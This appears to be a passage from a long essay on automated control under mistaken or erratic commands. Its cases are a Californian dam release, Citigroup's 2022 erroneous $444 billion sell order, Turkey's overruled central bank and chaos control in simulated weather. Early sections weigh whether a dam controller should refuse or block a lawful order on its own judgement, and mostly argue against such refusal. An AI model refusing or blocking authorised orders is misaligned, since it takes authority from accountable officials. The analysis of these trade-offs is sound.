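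An automated controller would have the same gaps if its designers simply copied the manual into software, and it could also contain outdated rules. GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers*, a review by Congress's audit office, found it unclear how far the Corps had reviewed or revised its manuals.

### Three controllers with the same order

Suppose an automated controller ran both dams and received the original instruction to bring the lakes down to their winter limits at once.

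A controller that followed the order literally would have opened the gates to channel capacity. Dan Vink, a local water consultant, said the Corps had planned to reach that flow within two hours. Local managers did not get the plan changed until the evening, when the surge would already have been on its way. The boards would still have been in the canals, and farmland and homes along the banks could have flooded.

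A controller that applied only flood limits might have done the same, because the plan was to release water at channel capacity and a check against that figure would have passed it. The limit would have to reflect the state of the river that day, including the boards and the people camping there. If its designers had managed this and the controller had capped the flows at the peak rates the Corps actually reached, it would have drained the extra water from Success Lake in about two and a half days and from Lake Kaweah in about nine. The slower release would have flooded nobody, but it would have been no smaller or more useful. Farmers would have lost about 32,000 acre-feet from storage, four times as much as they actually did.

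A controller that had to consult downstream managers first would have learned about the boards, the lack of winter demand and the state's inability to pump the water south. If it only had to consult them, it could still have recorded their objections and opened the gates, much as the Corps did at a lower flow. If it needed their consent, it would probably have kept the water in the lakes. But an irrigation district that wants full lakes for the summer could then also block a release needed before a storm, when towns downstream need space in the lakes for floodwater. Designers could waive the consent requirement in an emergency, but they would have to decide what counts as one.

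To prevent the release without giving anyone a veto, a controller would have had to compare the action with its purpose. The instruction to empty the lakes no longer mentioned Southern California, so the controller would have needed the president's original goal, along with a map of the state's canals. Caldwell's staff had both and saw the problem, but that did not stop the order.

### The democratic objection to a machine that refuses

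A machine that can refuse a lawful order takes authority from elected officials. Trump had won an election, and he issued the order explicitly to override state and local policies he considered harmful. If a dam's software could block him because irrigation districts objected, or because its programmers thought the release pointless, unelected people would be setting federal policy. Formal models give conditions for refusing a command, but somebody still has to choose those conditions.

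Human officials can also refuse an order, but they can be held responsible for their decision. A president can replace an officer for disobeying, and Congress can question officers about the orders they carried out. At a hearing in February, Representative Mike Levin pressed General Graham about the release, and Graham replied, "I don't know what happened to the water." Nobody can question software in that way, and its designers may have left the project years before it receives the order.

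This objection is weaker against limits set by elected officials. Congress authorises the Corps' dams and their purposes, and Trump's order required agencies to follow applicable law. A controller that enforced a legal limit on flooding would be carrying out one democratic decision against another. But the law apparently left Caldwell free to release the water, so a controller that refused because it judged the release useless would have substituted its judgement for the president's.

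A narrower power would avoid most of this problem. The controller could pause once, report that the water would not reach Southern California, and proceed if an official with the proper authority confirmed the order within the flood limits. Schiff asked whether the Corps had given the White House that warning before opening the gates. The pause would need a deadline, or the controller could block the order indefinitely by repeatedly asking for confirmation. It would also need an exception for floods. At Lake Kaweah, where local managers saw no flood risk, waiting a day for an answer would have done almost no harm.

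## Citigroup's mistaken order of May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The trader clicked through two warning windows in a row, so this order went ahead despite the kind of confirmation request that might have delayed the Californian dam release. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it.

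Two British regulators fined the brokerage a total of £61.6 million in 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices behaviour in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of large financial firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) trace the order through each of the bank's systems.

### From dollars to units

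A client had asked to sell futures on a global share index. Buying them would expose Citigroup to a fall in share prices, so the trader set out to sell some European shares as a hedge. The tool that normally helped to work out the basket of shares to sell was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order system.

PTE accepted an order's size either in dollars or in units of an index. The trader needed only about 7,550 units but typed 58 million into the units field. Dividing $444 billion by 58 million gives about $7,655 a unit, close to the index's previous close of $7,684.40.

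Another field on the screen normally multiplied the units by that closing value, which would have exposed the mistake. But the price feed was down, and PTE used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, and the trader, who expected 58 million, carried on. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them. An AI agent that relied on the same field would have made the same mistake, so PTE should have shown an error when the price was missing.

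### 711 warnings in one window

At 08:56, PTE opened a window with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the warnings came from hard limits, which the trader could not override, and the other 646 came from soft limits. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings together, and overrode them without scrolling down.

One soft limit applied to baskets worth more than $100 million in total. It was triggered, but without the price feed it produced only a message that PTE could not find the basket's value. The message was also at the bottom of the list.

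Traders had reason to take such warnings lightly. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a PTE warning that pointed to a real software fault, saying that traders often saw it because of problems with data and price limits. Three months earlier, the bank's own auditors had reported that managers were not monitoring how traders overrode soft limits in PTE.

The trader then clicked "OK" on a second window that showed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell. Too many alerts cannot explain this mistake.

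### Why the hard limits let so much through

The hard limits blocked any order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares of a single stock. They stopped 58 orders worth a total of $248 billion, out of 349 in the basket. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most passed.

A limit on each stock does little to limit the total. With 349 stocks, a limit of $2 billion each would allow a basket of $698 billion, larger than the mistaken one. Three days later, Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million, which would still allow a basket of $87 billion.

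The bank's New York desk had introduced a hard limit on the whole basket in 2013, and it stood at $4 billion in 2022. The bank had not extended it to London. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled every order before any reached the market, and Citigroup added one on 13 May.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created them in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
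| PTE's hard limits stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| PTE sent them to CitiSmart, the bank's trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| CitiSmart refused them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| CitiSmart's algorithm accepted them | 284 | $189 billion |
| CitiSmart suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They remained free to sell until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

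The table also shows why the regulators' headline figures differ. In its summary of the case, the FCA says the bank's controls blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through to the algorithm. The PRA puts the second figure at $196 billion because it counts the orders when they left PTE, before CitiSmart refused seven of them.

### How slicing limited the damage

The algorithm the trader had chosen, which worked as designed on 2 May, aims for the day's volume-weighted average price. It splits a large order into small ones and spreads them over the day, following the usual pattern of trading, to avoid pushing the price down too far.

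The algorithm sold the order in slices rather than all at once, which gave the trader time to cancel most of it. Between 08:56:40 and 09:10:30 the bank sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute. At that rate it passed the intended $58 million within the first minute, but more than 99 per cent of the $189 billion was still unsold when the trader cancelled.

The slices also hid the size of the order, because the exchanges received only a stream of small ones. Slicing only delays a mistake. If nobody had cancelled the order, the algorithm could have sold another $24.6 billion of shares that day.

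CitiSmart's own controls helped by suspending 242 orders. Most of the suspension alerts concerned the rate at which messages were going out, not the size of the orders. A control meant to detect trouble in the market stopped selling a stock once its price had moved 15 per cent, but it suspended only eight orders. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 per cent in March 2020 because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. The PRA thinks that the old threshold would have reduced the sales significantly. But the index fell by only about 4 per cent, so many of the stocks may never have moved 5 per cent.

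### The people who should have noticed

The team that monitored the bank's own algorithmic orders was on leave that morning, and a desk that normally handled clients' orders was covering for it. As the order entered CitiSmart, the covering desk received 284 alerts, one for each order worth more than $25 million. The alerts showed that the orders came from a single trader, but the desk didn't pass them on. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, phoning other desks and searching the news for a cause.

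A separate team watched for signs of disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. The covering desk had alerts that pointed to the source of the trouble but failed to act on them.

The trader found the mistake by chance at 09:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The bank's risk system should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion in shares, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. This was feedback control of a sort, because the trader compared the result with what the trade was meant to achieve. A program could run the same comparison every second. It would need its own record of the client's trade, because if it took the target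 from PTE, it would have treated $444 billion as correct.

### Testing the systems one at a time

Citigroup tested the controls inside each system but never tested the full path of an order from PTE through CitiSmart to the market. The PRA thought such a test could have revealed gaps between the systems' controls.

One such gap concerned orders that were large compared with normal trading in a stock. PTE blocked orders that traders sent straight to an exchange if they exceeded 95 per cent of the stock's average daily volume. For orders sent through CitiSmart's algorithms, PTE gave only a soft warning, at 30 per cent. The FCA found that the 95 per cent limit would have blocked every order in the mistaken basket. A test of PTE alone could confirm that both settings worked without checking whether CitiSmart would catch what PTE let through.

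Controls can also fail when someone removes a redundant one. In January 2021 the bank switched off a check in its order-routing software because CitiSmart already performed it. A bug disabled several other checks at the same time, and nobody noticed for four months. Then the software sent an exchange about 600 orders a second, more than a million in total, until the exchange alerted the bank and staff stopped it.

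In The TRADE's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*, Citigroup said the case arose from "an individual error" corrected within minutes. But the PRA had repeatedly criticised the bank's controls since 2018, so the bank should have had better systems in place to handle such an error.

### Choosing between hard and soft limits

A hard limit works best against orders that nobody could sensibly want. The mistaken basket was 111 times the New York desk's $4 billion limit. But if the trader had only added a zero and ordered $580 million, that limit would have let the order through, and the $100 million soft limit would have been the main defence. Soft limits suit orders that are unusual but could be right, if the warnings are few and clear enough for people to read.

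Hard limits can also block orders that people need. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than €20 million. Citigroup's staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction, with no price limit and no matching sale. The price jumped, then fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit was only partly to blame. CitiSmart should have split the orders beforehand, and the staff's hurried attempt to get around the limit caused the loss.

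A hard limit could do more harm in an emergency. Suppose a large client goes bankrupt and the bank has to sell $6 billion of shares before their price falls further. A $4 billion limit would block the sale. A limit that traders can raise themselves is no longer a hard limit, and they could also evade it by splitting the sale into two baskets of $3 billion. The bank would need someone outside the trading desk who can check the order and raise the limit quickly, even on a public holiday like 2 May. Airliner designers face the same choice when software limits what pilots can command.

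Any such increase should also expire. The price threshold that staff raised in March 2020 was still in force more than two years later, after the conditions that justified it had ended. The bank would also have to enforce its approval rules. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on another Citigroup desk changed a cap on the size of price quotes about 985 times without the bank's required approval.

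### Circuit breakers

Exchanges have a defence that does not depend on the bank's systems. A circuit breaker temporarily halts or restricts trading when prices move too far, giving people time to reassess (Chmiel, 2023). An exchange typically compares a stock's latest price with a reference price and pauses trading if the difference exceeds a set percentage.

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move sharply, regardless of who made a mistake or why, so it can work when everyone inside the bank has missed the mistake. But some of the harm happens before the halt. The halt also interrupts investors with good reasons to trade, and a faulty program may start selling again when trading resumes. A mistake spread across hundreds of stocks might move each of them too little to trigger a halt. The FCA does not mention any halts in its account of 2 May.

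Verena Ross, who chairs the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, said the crash again showed the central role of circuit breakers, according to FXEmpire's *Better derivatives data needed after LME nickel halt, says EU watchdog*. ESMA issued guidance on setting them in October 2023. Prices recovered within minutes on 2 May. Regulators looked at the trades but did not cancel them, investingLive's *European equity close* (2022) reported, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

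### Guidance on AI in trading

Regulators in Britain and the EU have since revisited trading controls, mostly by explaining existing rules. In August 2025, the FCA published a review of firms that trade with their own money. The review introduced no new rules, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) deals with AI directly but is not binding. It draws on checks that ESMA and national regulators made in 2024 because of the 2022 crash. EU law already requires firms that use trading algorithms to have hard limits, and ESMA says that a limit which a trader or desk can override does not count as one. ESMA expects limits on the whole order as well as on each slice.

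EU trading rules do not mention AI specifically, so ESMA explains how they apply to it. A firm should consider retesting a trading program after retraining its machine-learning components, and should watch for small adjustments that add up to a large untested change. It must be able to explain how AI affects the program's decisions and, if it bought the program from a supplier, to stop it without the supplier's consent. The rules apply even when a person approves each order, if a program has chosen the order's price, timing or size. They do not cover an AI program that only suggests investments if a person then trades without an algorithm, though ESMA still expects the firm to guard against mistaken orders.

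The EU's AI Act does not class AI trading as high-risk, and CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* describes the resulting regulation as relatively light. This could change, because the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year.

ESMA also recommends that traders should have to take an active step to override a soft limit, such as re-entering the order's details. That might make a person recheck the units field. An AI agent could re-enter the same figures without reconsidering them, so overriding a soft limit on an agent's order would need confirmation from a person, or from a separate program with its own record of the trade's purpose.

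## Turkey's interest rates and the power to overrule a central bank

In the last four months of 2021, Turkey's central bank cut its main interest rate from 19 to 14 per cent, although inflation was about four times the bank's 5 per cent target. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan wanted cheaper borrowing, and he had dismissed the bank's last three governors, according to Central Banking's *Turkey's currency hits new low after further rate cut*. By October 2022, official inflation had passed 85 per cent. Erdoğan overrode the central bank on purpose and the low rates lasted until June 2023, whereas Citigroup's trader overrode soft limits by mistake and cancelled the order within minutes.

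A central bank controls inflation mainly through its policy rate, the rate it charges commercial banks for short-term loans. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so people spend less and firms find it harder to raise prices.

### Commands that people see coming

An economy, unlike a dam, can respond to a command before it is given, because people act on the commands they expect. A union that expects 10 per cent inflation asks for a 10 per cent pay rise, and the employer raises prices to pay for it. The expectation has then caused some of the inflation before the central bank has done anything.

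Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policymaker who makes the best choice at every moment can still fail to get the outcome they want, because people anticipate those choices. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and says it will not protect houses there. But people build anyway, because they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the better choice. Economists call this a time-consistency problem, and Kydland and Prescott won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for their work on it.

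Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, studied the same problem in inflation. In a common version of the model, the policymaker tries to minimise this loss:

loss = a(b(π − πe) − k)² + π²

- π is inflation, and πe is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages and prices.
- b is the rise in output, in per cent, for each percentage point of surprise inflation. Inflation that people expected has no effect on output, because wages already allow for it.
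- k is how far above its normal level the policymaker wants output to be.
- a is the weight the policymaker puts on output relative to inflation.

The policymaker chooses π after people have settled on πe. The loss is smallest where its derivative is zero:

ab(b(π − πe) − k) + π = 0

People understand the policymaker's incentives, so on average they expect the inflation they get. Setting πe equal to π removes the surprise and leaves π = abk.

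With a = 1, b = 0.5 and k = 4, inflation is 2 per cent, and output is no higher than it would be with stable prices. This extra inflation is called the inflation bias. The loss is 4² + 2² = 20, compared with 16 if the policymaker could commit to zero inflation.

A promise of zero inflation does not solve the problem. If people believe it, the policymaker does best by creating 1.6 per cent inflation, which raises output by 0.8 per cent and cuts the loss to 12.8. If people then expect 1.6 per cent, the best choice becomes 1.92 per cent, and inflation climbs until it reaches 2 per cent. If the policymaker then goes back to zero while people still expect 2 per cent, output falls 1 per cent below normal and the loss rises to 25.

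Reputation can help policymakers keep their promises, as Barro and Gordon showed. Suppose people respond to a broken promise by expecting 2 per cent inflation for a year. Breaking the promise then reduces the policymaker's loss by 3.2 this year and raises it by 4 next year. A policymaker who gives next year's loss more than 80 per cent of the weight of this year's will keep the promise, but one who faces an election in six months may not.

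### Turkey's rates from 2021 to 2024

Erdoğan removed the central bank governor, Naci Ağbal, on 20 March 2021, two days after the bank had raised its interest rate to 19 per cent. The new governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, began cutting the rate on 23 September. Bloomberg News' *Turkey Delivers Unexpected Rate Cut After Erdogan Pressure* (2021) reports that all but one of the 23 economists surveyed had expected no change.

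FocusEconomics' *Turkey* (2021) reported a larger cut on 21 October, a week after three members of the bank's rate-setting committee lost their posts. The November cut came the day after Erdoğan publicly attacked high interest rates, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey's central bank cuts rate again despite nosediving lira* (2021). The bank cut rates again in August and September 2022, when official inflation was about 80 per cent.

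| Decision | Policy rate | Latest annual inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2021 | 18% | 19% |
| 21 October 2021 | 16% | 20% |
| 18 November 2021 | 15% | 20% |
| 16 December 2021 | 14% | 21% |
| 22 September 2022 | 12% | 80% |
| 23 February 2023 | 8.5% | 58% |
| 22 June 2023 | 15% | 40% |
| 21 December 2023 | 42.5% | 62% |
| 21 March 2024 | 50% | 67% |
| 26 December 2024 | 47.5% | 47% |

Inflation fell between late 2022 and mid-2023 partly because the December 2021 price jump dropped out of the twelve-month comparison. The policy changed only after Erdoğan won the May 2023 presidential election. He appointed a new economic team, including Hafize Gaye Erkan as governor, and the bank raised its rate from 8.5 to 42.5 per cent in seven months. Erkan resigned in February 2024, and her successor, Fatih Karahan, raised the rate to 50 per cent.

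The correction was slow. Inflation rose again, to a second peak of 75 per cent in May 2024, and did not fall below the policy rate until that September (Daily Sabah, 2024). It was still 30.9 per cent in December 2025 (IMF, 2026). *Turkey revives one-week repo auctions* (Nazli, 2026) reports that the policy rate was still 37 per cent in August 2026. The economy kept growing, though, by 4.5 per cent in 2023 and 3.2 per cent in 2024 (World Bank, 2025).

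### Separating the cuts from energy prices and the lira

Other factors were also pushing prices up. In December 2021 the bank blamed the exchange rate, supply constraints and the global rise in food prices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Central Bank cuts key interest rate to 14 percent*. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then drove up the cost of energy, most of which Turkey imports. But the euro area also relies on imported energy, and its inflation peaked at 10.6 per cent in October 2022, when Turkey's passed 85 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two economies differ in many ways, but energy alone cannot plausibly explain so large a gap.

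The lira's fall is harder to separate from the rate cuts, because they helped to cause it. A dollar cost 9.52 lira at the end of 21 October 2021 and 15.61 after the December cut, so a dollar's worth of imported gas cost 64 per cent more in lira within eight weeks. If the dollar price of gas also rises by 50 per cent, the two increases multiply and the lira price rises by 146 per cent.

The timing suggests people were acting on the commands they expected. The lira was already falling before the December meeting because traders expected another cut, Bianet reported, and the dollar rose from 15.11 to 15.61 lira when the bank announced the cut.

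Other shocks can also move a currency, so the reason for the bank's policy change matters. In *Exchange Rate and Inflation Under Weak Monetary Policy*, Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee (2022) treat Turkey as an unusually clean experiment because the change came from the government's belief that high interest rates cause inflation, rather than from economic conditions. They compare the results with a standard economic model. They argue that the order to keep rates low, and the frequent replacement of officials to enforce it, led the bank to violate the Taylor principle, the rule that a central bank should raise its rate by more than inflation has risen.

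If a central bank does not raise interest rates enough as inflation rises, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms. In September 2021 Turkey's policy rate was about 1 percentage point below inflation, and a year later it was about 68 points below. This gave people good reason to borrow lira and buy dollars or goods before prices rose further, which pushed inflation higher still.

Interest rates on government bonds and consumer loans rose despite the central bank's cuts, because the bank had lost its influence over what lenders expected, according to a summary of the study, Economic Policy's *Unorthodox Monetary Policy Leads to Rising Inflation and a Depreciating Currency*. This evidence indicates that the cuts were a major cause of the inflation, but not exactly how much of it they caused.

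### The government's case for low rates

Erdoğan argued that high interest rates had kept several developing countries stagnant, and said Turkey was moving to a strategy based on investment, jobs, production and exports (TRT World, *Turkiye's central bank slashes interest rate to 14% in anticipated cut*). A cheaper lira makes Turkish goods more competitive abroad. The central bank said in November 2021 that strong exports were improving the country's current account, its balance of payments with the rest of the world, and that this improvement was vital for stable prices (Daily Sabah, 2021).

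Parts of this case are sound. Raising rates does not produce more gas or wheat, and many central banks prefer to wait when they think a price shock will pass. Turkish exports grew, and output rose by more than 5 per cent in 2022. But waiting is safe only while people expect inflation to come back down, and Turkey's central bank kept cutting rates long after that expectation had weakened.

Erdoğan wanted low rates throughout, so his command was not erratic. It was mistaken if he expected low rates to reduce inflation. The bank could not keep rates low and also meet its official inflation target of 5 per cent, and the president could dismiss officials who chose the target over low rates.

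### What an override should cost

One remedy is to let someone who dislikes inflation more than the government does set interest rates. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can benefit from such a conservative central banker. In the example above, a banker who puts half as much weight on output as the government does (a = 0.5) lowers average inflation from 2 to 1 per cent.

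Appointing a central banker who cares only about prices has a drawback in a crisis. Suppose a shock cuts output by 6 per cent when people expect no inflation. The banker would hold inflation at zero and let output fall by the full 6 per cent, leaving the government with a loss of (6 + 4)² = 100. The government would prefer 4 per cent inflation, which would reduce its loss to 80. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation.

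Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) adds an override to this arrangement. The government appoints a conservative banker but can dismiss the banker at a cost. The best cost is above zero but finite, and the same figures show why:

- If an override costs nothing, the government takes over every year, because even in a normal year it gains 3.2 by surprising people. People see this coming, so inflation returns to 2 per cent and the banker's views make no difference.
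- If the cost is infinite, nobody can ever overrule the banker. Average inflation is zero, but the economy takes the full force of every crisis.
- If the cost is 10, the government leaves the banker alone in normal years. In the crisis an override would gain it 20, so the threat is real. The banker can avoid dismissal by allowing about 1.2 per cent inflation, just enough to make the override no longer worth its cost.

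In the third case, the government never has to dismiss anyone. The arithmetic leaves out the small rise in expected inflation that would occur as people allowed for the chance of a crisis.

*Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that a suitable inflation target can remove the bias without a conservative banker and without weakening the response to shocks, at least when shocks to output do not persist. The target has to be lower than the inflation society wants. In the example, it would be minus 2 per cent, and the bias would raise actual inflation to zero. But a target does not bind a government that can change it whenever it likes.

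In Turkey the president could replace the central bank governor by decree, so the law did almost nothing to deter him from overruling the bank. The economic damage was large, but it fell mainly on households and came too late to stop the next rate cut. To deter a bad override, the consequences have to fall quickly on the person who orders it.

### AI in simulated economies

In 2020, Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce presented the AI Economist, an early experiment with AI in economic policy. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, built houses, traded and paid income tax, while an AI planner set the tax rates. Both the workers and the planner learned by trial and error. The planner's taxes scored 16 per cent higher than a leading formula from tax theory on a measure that multiplied equality by productivity. The workers also learned to game the taxes by earning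 a lot in one period and little in the next. Nobody gave the planner changing or contradictory goals, so the experiment did not test erratic commands.

More recently, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, used language models to simulate the committee that sets American interest rates. Twelve AI agents each received economic data and a profile of a real member. They discussed the economy, named the rates they favoured, then voted on a rate the chair proposed. If a majority rejected it, the median of the members' preferred rates replaced it.

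The researchers tested the system on 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. Its average error was 0.083 percentage points, and it correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change in 91 per cent of meetings. It did worst in 2022 and 2023, when it underestimated the largest rises. Each test started from the actual rate before the meeting, so errors could not build up. The language model could reproduce 97 per cent of the real decisions from memory. However, the system's error was only slightly larger for the 22 meetings after the model's training data ended, which suggests that memory does not explain the results.

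Kazinnik and Sinclair then simulated a president who wanted the rate cut by a full percentage point. When only the chair knew of the demand and proposed the full cut, the other members voted it down, and the resulting rate was 3.80 per cent instead of 3.81. When the president made the demand in public, the agents shifted their own preferences and the rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points, although the announcement contained no new economic information. A public demand for a rise raised the rate by a similar amount.

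The failure of private pressure depends partly on the rule that a rejected proposal defaults to the median, and on the president being unable to replace the members. The researchers also ran each case only five times, with data for one meeting. In another experiment, set in a faltering economy with stubborn inflation, they filled four of the twelve seats first with members who favoured high rates, then with members who favoured low ones. The year-end rate was 4.06 per cent with the first group and 2.38 per cent with the second. Replacing members, as happened in Turkey in October 2021, had a far larger effect than pressuring the chair.

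Two other systems predict rate decisions or market reactions but do not set rates. Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, reported that their system predicted American rate decisions in 2023 and 2024 with 93.75 per cent accuracy. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) used 30 simulated traders to read transcripts of the European Central Bank's press conferences and forecast interest rates. The traders' disagreement had a correlation of about 0.5 with later market volatility, so a central bank could use such a tool to test a statement before publishing it.

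A language model that set interest rates might give too little weight to inflation. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) had one judge economic policies in 640 scenarios, 100 times each. The scenarios differed in their outcomes for growth, unemployment, inflation, inequality and debt. Inflation and debt had only a secondary influence on the model's judgements, whereas Rogoff's conservative banker gives inflation more weight than society does. A developer could, however, train or instruct a model to behave differently.

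*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) presents a way to train a model on the consequences of its decisions. A small language model is placed inside six simulated economies, where at each turn it chooses a policy lever and the size of the change. The simulator rejects any choice outside hard limits and subtracts a penalty from the model's score. It then moves the economy forward one period, and the model cannot undo what has happened.

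Dubey and colleagues have not yet reported how well trained models perform, but they found a problem with the scoring when they tested hand-picked actions. When a shock raised firms' costs, raising interest rates worsened the short-term score, increasing the loss from 2,664 to 2,996, even though a rate rise can plausibly steady the economy later. A model trained on that score would learn to delay rate rises, as a politician might before an election. The researchers plan to compare scores over one quarter with scores over periods of up to three years.

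### Whether a machine could commit more credibly

A machine has some advantages over a central bank governor, who may fear losing the job. The machine has no such fear, and its owner can publish the rule it follows. Outsiders could test how it responds to thousands of invented crises before it takes over. If inflation bias came only from the weakness of individual officials, a machine might remove that bias.

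But people have to trust the owner as well as the machine. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, modelled a policymaker who makes the best possible plan but has a fixed chance of breaking it. The same idea applies to a machine whose owner may reprogram it. Suppose the machine in the earlier example is programmed to deliver zero inflation, but people think there is a one in four chance that the government will take over this year and choose the inflation rate itself. They will then expect about 0.42 per cent inflation. Even if the government does nothing and the machine delivers zero inflation, output will fall about 0.2 per cent below normal because people had allowed for a takeover.

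Reprogramming a machine may also cause less backlash than dismissing a governor. Ağbal's dismissal was public, and the lira fell sharply when markets reopened. A government could change a few lines of code, or the goals in an AI agent's instructions, without anyone outside noticing. The public could not punish a broken promise it could not see, which would weaken the reputation effect that Barro and Gordon described. The views expressed by Kazinnik and Sinclair's agents changed when their input text included a public demand, so a government might influence a similar machine without changing its code.

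The owner could make the machine harder to override by publishing every change before it takes effect, requiring a vote of the legislature or giving another institution a veto. An independent body would also have to check that the machine in use matched the published version. Removing the override altogether would go too far, because nobody could then correct a fault in the program or respond to a crisis that its designers had not foreseen. These safeguards could give people reason to trust that the machine will follow its stated policy, but most of them would protect a human governor too. Turkey's president could replace the central bank governor by decree in 2021, and he could probably have replaced a program in the same way.

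## Experiments in steering simulated weather

Unlike an economy, the atmosphere is not affected by what commands people expect. It is hard to control because it magnifies small disturbances, but researchers have used this to steer simulated weather with very small pushes. This sensitivity also makes mistaken commands hard to reverse and means that late ones need larger pushes.

### Why small differences ruin a forecast

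In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz cut the last few decimals from the starting numbers of a computer forecast and got completely different weather, as *Neural Operator-Based Nonlinear Nudging for Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2025) recounts. He later showed the same effect in three equations, a simplified model of air circulating as it is warmed from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(r − z) − y

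dz/dt = xy − bz

- x is the speed of the circulation, and its sign gives the direction.
- y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking air.
- z measures how far the change of temperature with height departs from a straight line.
- σ, r and b are constants, usually 10, 28 and 8/3.

On a graph, the three values trace a shape like a butterfly. They circle one wing for a while, then switch to the other at irregular intervals. Nothing in the equations is random, but they are what mathematicians call chaotic, meaning that two runs that start almost identically soon switch wings at different times.

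Suppose a disturbance doubles every two days. In two weeks it doubles seven times and becomes 128 times as large, so an error of 0.1 °C in today's temperature grows to 12.8 °C and the forecast is useless. Halving the original error extends the useful forecast by only two days.

Growth also explains why an opposite command given later does not undo an earlier one. A push of one unit on Monday grows into a difference of eight units by Sunday. A one-unit push in the opposite direction on Sunday leaves seven units, which keep doubling. Cancelling the first push would take eight units, applied in a new pattern because the disturbance has moved and changed shape. Nobody can measure that pattern directly, because the weather without the push never occurred.

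### Pushing a three-variable atmosphere

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested whether a controller could keep Lorenz's model on one wing of the butterfly. Their control simulation experiment works like this:

1. A computer runs the equations to produce a "true" atmosphere, which the controller can't inspect.
2. Every eight time steps the controller receives measurements with random errors. It combines them with its last forecast to estimate the current state, a process called data assimilation.
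3. From three slightly different estimates, it runs three forecasts about 300 steps ahead, or four loops around a wing. Such a set of forecasts is called an ensemble.
4. If none of the forecasts switches wings, the controller does nothing. If one does, it calculates the difference between that forecast and one that stays.
5. It scales this difference to a fixed size and uses it to push the true atmosphere at each of the next seven steps. Then new measurements arrive and the cycle repeats.

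Miyoshi and Sun made 40 runs for each push size and counted a run as a success if the atmosphere stayed on one wing for 8,000 steps.

| Size of each push | Success when measuring x, y and z | Success when measuring only x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 97.5% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 97.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 82.5% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| 0.3 | 72.5% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 90% |

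A push of 0.03 is about 5 per cent of the distance the controlled atmosphere moved in one step. Random pushes did not work, so the direction mattered as well as the size. The controller rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than two and a half loops.

Larger pushes often did worse. At 0.4 they were about as large as the atmosphere's own movement, and the controller applied some of them to prevent a switch that would never have happened. Miyoshi and Sun reran the experiment without the pushes that had been unnecessary or ineffective. This lowered the success rate for smaller pushes, because pushes that seemed to fail had been adding up, but raised it considerably for pushes above 0.2. False alarms therefore did more harm when the controller used strong pushes.

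Oddly, the controller did better with large pushes when it measured only x. Perhaps its less certain forecasts differed more from one another, so at least one showed a coming switch earlier.

*Partial control of chaos*, a 2018 study, also found that control can be weaker than the disturbances it works against. In its version of Lorenz's system, corrections of up to 0.055 kept the system out of an unwanted state despite disturbances of up to 0.080.

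### From extreme events to typhoons

In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used a model with 40 variables, arranged like weather stations around a circle of latitude. Forecast errors in the model double about every 2.1 days. They defined extreme events as the 200 highest peaks in a century, or about two a year, and had the controller try to prevent them.

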